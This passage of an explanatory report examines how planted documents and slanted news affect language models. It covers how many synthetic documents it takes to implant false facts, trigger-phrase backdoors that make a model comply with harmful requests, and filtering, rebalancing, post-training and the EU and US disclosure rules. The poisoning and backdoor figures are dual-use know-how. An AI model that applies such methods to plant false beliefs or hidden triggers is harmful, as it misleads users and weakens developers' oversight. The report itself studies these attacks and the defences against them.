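Slocum and colleagues also varied the number of documents. Models typically began to accept a false fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 1 to 5 million tokens in total. By 10,000 documents, acceptance was high for technical errors and for false events set within the period the training data covered, but claims that contradicted basic knowledge needed more documents.

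That is 8 to 40 times the 250 documents that made models produce nonsense. But it is unclear whether a few thousand documents would be enough in a corpus of any size, or whether they would need to outweigh the documents that say otherwise.

The answer could differ between nonsense and false facts because, in the earlier counting formula, a continuation's probability depends only on how often it follows a given stretch of text. If a trigger phrase appears only in planted documents, the model only ever sees nonsense follow it, and a billion more pages about other things don't change that. But if the planted documents make a false claim about a well-known event, the model also sees all the accurate reports of that event, which make the false continuation less likely.

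This invented example has 5,000 planted documents on one event. The last column shows what happens if the rest of the corpus doubles in size but keeps the same mix of subjects.

| Coverage of the event | Accurate documents | Planted share of documents on the event | Share after the corpus doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Thin | 500 | 91% | 83% |
| Heavy | 500,000 | 1.0% | 0.5% |

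On this reasoning, the effect depends on the planted share of the text on that subject, provided there are also enough planted documents for the model to learn from. If the corpus has nothing else on the subject, a fixed number of them could be enough at any scale.

The experiments that suggest a fixed number of planted examples is enough do not contradict this, because they varied only the amount of unrelated text. Souly and colleagues also planted examples in post-training data to make a model comply with harmful requests after a trigger phrase. Increasing the other data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. But the examples that most directly opposed the planted ones were harmful requests that the model refused, and the researchers always used equal numbers of the two. They did not test what happens when opposing examples far outnumber planted ones.

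Slocum and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that when documents in a corpus disagree, models tend to follow the more frequent claim. The result on Texas and California is compatible with this, even though the correct answer is easy to find. The 100 million planted tokens covered only 100 comparisons, so there may well have been more text with the wrong answer than with the right one.

The simple count explains the false facts about baking and golf less well. Llama 3.3 had presumably been trained on far more than 10,000 documents giving the temperature for cakes as about 350°F, and it still adopted the false figure. This may be partly because the added text came after all the original training, as with the scripted Chinese news, and because the invented documents made up half of that text. A false report mixed into an ordinary corpus from the start might need many more copies, so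 2,000 to 10,000 documents is probably a low estimate for a well-covered subject.

The formula also leaves out what a model has learned about related subjects. A strange claim can conflict with the rest of the corpus even if no document denies it. Slocum and colleagues found that, on most of their measures, the probability a model assigned to a false answer before the training explained nearly 60% of the variation in how well the false fact took hold. Models need less text to learn a plausible falsehood, whether or not anyone has rebutted it.

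It is unclear how much repetition it takes to overwrite something a model already knows, according to *Layer of Truth* (2025), which tracks how facts inside a model shift as it trains on repeated misinformation. An experiment could settle this by pretraining models from scratch with a fixed number of planted documents and a varying number of accurate ones on the same subject. None of the studies described here did this.

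Even the evidence on events that a corpus doesn't cover is weaker than it looks. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events from after the end of the training data and taught the model that they had not happened. The unaltered model often gave the false version already, because nothing in its training data pointed to the surprising outcome. The high scores for these false claims therefore partly reflect what the model would have said anyway.

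Still, the difference between subjects with no other coverage and subjects with a lot suggests that planted news is most likely to work in a data void. If a model's training data ends in the week a false story appears, the model may learn only the false version. Training data collected later can include corrections, if someone publishes them and lets crawlers collect them.

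## Filtering, rebalancing and disclosure

Developers can try to counter slanted news data before training, by removing text or changing the mix of sources, or afterwards, by post-training the model. Governments have mostly asked for disclosure instead. Researchers have rarely tested these measures on slanted news, so much of the evidence comes from related problems.

### Removing a subject before training

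O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a model stays ignorant of a subject removed from its training text. They chose biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, one on the full text and others on filtered text.

The filter has two stages. The first searches every training document for technical terms, using a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject, and flags any document that contains two or more. This search takes little computing power and cleared over 90% of the documents. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then checked which of the rest were really about the subject. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

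The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. Many of these were probably harmless. In the text for the final stage, where the researchers tried both versions, the classifier cleared nearly half of the flagged documents.

On questions about the removed subject, the filtered models did no better than chance when they had to score each answer without seeing the alternatives. Their scores on unrelated knowledge did not fall. The researchers then trained the models on 300 million tokens of text about the subject. The filtered models resisted this training for more than ten times as long as models that had learned the subject and then had post-training to suppress it.

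However, the filtered models could still answer the questions when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Filtering the training corpus therefore does little about the text a model retrieves, which needs separate measures, such as the list of excluded sites that GDI tested.

### Why slant is harder to filter than a subject

O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering works equally well for every kind of unwanted behaviour. They cite two studies in which models trained on data filtered to remove toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful replies. They suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge, while a general tendency, such as rudeness or a set of principles, doesn't depend on particular facts and may come from many kinds of text. If this hypothesis is right, filtering may work less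 well on political slant, which seems to be a general tendency.

Slant is also hard to detect from an article's words. A document about modifying viruses contains words that few other documents use, but a one-sided article about taxes may contain the same words as a fair one. The slant may come from facts the article leaves out, which a filter can't restore.

Ceron and colleagues propose removing heavily politicised text from pretraining data, citing the biology experiment, but they did not test this. In the first version of their study, their classifier recognised 66% of the left-leaning news articles in a test and 66% of the right-leaning ones. A filter with those rates would reduce a corpus of 200 left-leaning and 100 right-leaning documents to 68 and 34. The corpus would have far less political text but the same two-to-one ratio. A filter that recognised one side better than the other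 would also change the ratio.

Even a perfect filter might leave a model with little information about the arguments over migration or taxation, and make it depend more on whatever pages it retrieved. Left-leaning and right-leaning documents make up about 6% of the main OLMo 3 corpus, so filtering them all out would remove a share similar to that removed in the biology experiment.

Filtering works better on a specific false report, because the report has names and details to search for. But a search for those details also finds the articles that rebut the report. A developer who removed every document about the supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine would remove the fact-checks along with the propaganda.

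Removing text can change a bias if the developer knows which documents affect it, as Brunet and colleagues showed with *New York Times* articles. But researchers can't yet identify such documents reliably in a corpus of billions.

### Equal space or accuracy

A developer could change the proportions of left-leaning and right-leaning text in the training data instead of removing political text. The main OLMo 3 corpus has 1.8 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. To balance them, the developer could use each right-leaning document 1.8 times on average, or discard about 43% of the left-leaning ones. Either method takes little computing power, but repeating documents encourages memorisation and discarding them loses information.

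Giving both sides of a question equal weight in the training data can make a model less accurate. In a hypothetical set of news documents, 600 support a tax increase and 300 oppose it, while 900 correctly state that a vaccine doesn't cause a certain disease and 30 claim that it does. Equal weight is defensible for the tax, because the disagreement is partly about values. For the vaccine, it would make each false document count 30 times as much as each true one. If the model's probability for a claim matched the claim's weighted share of the documents, the probability it gave the false claim would rise from about 3% to 50%.

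Left-leaning and right-leaning documents also come from different kinds of source. In the first version of their study, Ceron and colleagues examined the 25 largest sources of political text in the corpus used for the late stage of OLMo 2's pretraining. Well-known news outlets among them supplied 14% of the left-leaning documents and 1% of the right-leaning ones, while blogs supplied 7% of the left-leaning documents and 21% of the right-leaning ones. The right-leaning text also included pages from Conservapedia and the Institute for Creation Research, both of which the researchers describe as fundamentalist Christian resources.

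That corpus had about three left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. A developer who repeated the right-leaning text three times to balance them would mostly add weight to blogs and creationist pages, which represent conservative journalism poorly. Licensing more articles from conservative newspapers and magazines would avoid this, but would cost money.

The alternative is to weight outlets by their record for accuracy. Developers would probably rely on rating organisations such as Media Bias/Fact Check to judge that record. Any error or lean in the ratings would affect every model trained with them.

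Whoever sets the weights for news sources can also favour their own views. A government could press developers to count its preferred outlets as reliable, and a company could give extra weight to publishers it has deals with. Outsiders would struggle to detect this because the weights are normally secret.

The evidence that rebalancing would work is indirect. Feng and colleagues trained existing models further on partisan text instead of changing the original training mix, and Cao and colleagues added the missing Chinese news to the question rather than to the training corpus.

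### Changing a political lean after pretraining

A small amount of post-training can change a model's political answers, and the change can carry over to languages that don't appear in the post-training examples. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) first compared 15 models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, using 239 statements from voting-advice tools that Ceron and colleagues also used later. They kept only the six models whose answers were reasonably stable when the wording changed.

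Five of the six models leaned left on average, and their answers differed little between languages. The clearest exception was environmental protection, which the models supported more strongly in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. Surveys show that public opinion varies widely between European countries, so the models were not simply reproducing the views of each language's speakers.

The researchers then made a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of each of two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5. The training prompts asked the model to agree or disagree with 5,000 left-leaning and 5,000 right-leaning statements from English-language party manifestos. Each statement appeared twice, once with each order of the two options, which gave 20,000 examples per version. For the left-leaning version, the preferred reply agreed with left-leaning statements and disagreed with right-leaning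 ones, and the researchers reversed these preferences for the right-leaning version. Training raised the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other one.

On most policies, the answers moved in the intended direction by similar amounts in all five languages. The right-leaning training had a larger effect because the models already leaned left.

The effect was weaker when the models wrote freely. The researchers asked them for opinionated summaries on subjects such as privatisation, and another language model scored the results. Right-leaning training made the summaries less left-leaning on nearly every subject, but almost all of them still leaned left. The training examples had the same agree-or-disagree format as the main questionnaire, so practice with that format may explain some of the larger effect there. A developer who checked only the questionnaire could overestimate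 how much the model had changed.

Weeber and colleagues tested only two small models and five widely used Western languages, and they warn that the results could differ for Chinese or Arabic. Waight and colleagues' experiment with scripted news gives a reason to expect a difference, since post-training in Chinese weakened the slant more than post-training in English did. English examples may therefore change a model's answers in German without removing a slant it learned from Chinese text.

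Large developers may be able to do more. Yifei Liu and colleagues, cited by Weeber and colleagues, found that newer versions of ChatGPT leaned less to the left than older ones. Post-training isn't necessarily the cause of the shift, because OpenAI may also have changed the pretraining text.

The method is easy to use, which is also the main argument against relying on it. The same 10,000 statements produced a left-leaning or a right-leaning model, depending on which replies the researchers preferred. A company or government could use the method to promote its own position and call the result neutral. Weeber and colleagues withheld their altered models because someone could use them to run political bots on social media.

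### Giving the same answer in every language

A company could remove differences between a model's answers in different languages by translating each question into English and the answer back. Waight and colleagues warn that this would hide the influence of state media without removing all of it, because scripted news in Chinese can shift English answers too.

A model that gives similar answers in different languages is not necessarily neutral. The models in Weeber and colleagues' study gave similar answers in five languages, and most of the models leaned left in all five.

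Translation could also hide useful local knowledge. ChatGPT was less over-optimistic about Chinese companies when Cao and colleagues asked in Mandarin, so translating those questions into English might increase the error. Translation would also make answers slower and more expensive.

### The European Union's summary of training content

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The rule covers every training stage and applies to open models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the required format and the relevant dates.

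| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | A new model needs a summary by the time it goes on the EU market |
| 2 August 2026 | The EU's AI Office can enforce the rule |
| 2 August 2027 | Models released before August 2025 also need a summary |

A developer that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

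The Commission designed the template largely to help copyright holders, but the notice also mentions researchers who study a model's limitations and companies that want to check how diverse its data is. The amount the summary reveals about news depends on how the developer obtained the news.

| Route | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Its own crawler | The crawler's name, the dates, the types of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
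| Common Crawl or another large public dataset | The dataset's name and a link, and how the developer selected any part it used |
| Licences from publishers | Whether it has any, and whether they cover text, images, audio or video |
| Retrieval | Nothing |

Smaller companies can list the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. For a large developer, the top 10% could be very informative, since a small share of sites usually supplies most of the text. But a developer that gets its news from Common Crawl doesn't have to list the domains, and one that licenses articles doesn't have to name the publishers. No developer has to state how much text came from each source. Developers only have to report which of three ranges the total amount of text falls into, and the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

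#### What developers have published

At first the large companies published little about their training data. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* describes the brief notes that OpenAI released with GPT-5 and Google released with Gemini 3 in 2025, which were far less detailed than the template requires. Open-source developers were ahead on disclosure in March 2026, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press.

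Many more summaries appeared around the start of enforcement. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin had found 39 by early August 2026. By the start of December its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80, along with 46 models that seemed to need a summary but had none that the researchers could find. The lab grades each summary from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness.

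| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

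The missing summaries include those for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Some of these models may not need their own, because one summary can cover several models trained on the same data. AIAL calls its list preliminary.

The summaries reveal very little about news sources. According to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), no developer had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most developers that used Common Crawl didn't state which releases they used. The release affects how much propaganda the training data could contain, because the archive had very few pages from the Pravda network's main English site until late 2024.

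The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

#### Whether better summaries would help

Filling in the template takes little work compared with training a model. The greater risk to a developer is that a list of domains could help competitors copy its sources and copyright holders sue it. Publishers and journalists object that the template gives too much weight to these commercial concerns. The European Federation of Journalists, in *AI* (2025), accused the Commission of giving in to big technology companies at the expense of authors.

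*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes rules like these on more basic grounds, arguing that the required disclosures often don't match the rules' stated goals, that regulators struggle to check them, and that published information may not change what developers do. Outsiders can't confirm a summary by questioning the model, because a model may not reproduce a text it has learned from. Showing that a developer left something out is even harder, unless the investigator already knows which documents to look for.

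Even a complete and accurate list of domains would be a poor guide to slant. Most of the Chinese state-coordinated wording that Waight and colleagues found would appear under domains with no known link to government or news. A list also can't show which events an outlet ignored.

Access to the text itself would be more useful. Shen and colleagues describe several levels of access, from a service for checking whether a given document is in the corpus to samples or the whole corpus. Random samples would let outsiders measure political content as Ceron and colleagues did for open models. Developers have business reasons to refuse, and samples might contain personal information. The Commission recommends only that developers voluntarily tell copyright holders who ask whether they scraped a particular domain.

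Published lists could also help people who want to influence models. A government could see which outlets supply the most text and pressure them or the developers that use their text. A propagandist could learn which sites are worth imitating. The template doesn't require developers to prefer any outlet, so this would be a misuse of the list.

### The US order on ideological neutrality

The United States has used government purchasing instead. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires models not to favour "ideological dogmas", and developers not to build in partisan judgements on purpose unless the user asks for them or can easily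 see them.

The order does not restrict the models that companies sell to anyone else. A vendor can meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. A vendor that breaks its contract and fails to correct the problem must pay the cost of withdrawing the model.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued on 11 December, gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Agencies must request a vendor's acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, resources for users, and a way to report biased answers. They may also request more, including the results of the vendor's own bias tests and any steps in training that affect accuracy. The guidance does not require a list of training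 sources or set a score that a model must reach. It expires after two years unless the office extends it.

These demands are light, since most large developers already publish such documents. They may also do little about bias from news text. The order forbids developers from intentionally building in a partisan judgement, but a model may pick up a political lean from its corpus without anyone intending it. A developer that post-trains a model to offset such a lean is making a deliberate political choice, and the order provides no test for whether the result is neutral. The truth-seeking principle could cover a factual error that a model learned from the news, if someone noticed the error.

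Critics can fairly object that the government has defined neutrality to suit its own politics. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma to avoid, and gives no example from the right. Its examples of biased models mostly concern images and refusals, which it attributes to developers' choices rather than to news. The later guidance is worded more neutrally. Its statement of the principle omits diversity programmes, and Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) notes that the word "woke" appears only in the order's title.

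A company that wants federal contracts has a reason to move its models towards the views of whichever administration is in office. Agencies can already ask developers about training steps that affect accuracy, and a future administration could use those questions to penalise developers for relying on newspapers it dislikes. The current guidance contains no instruction to do this.
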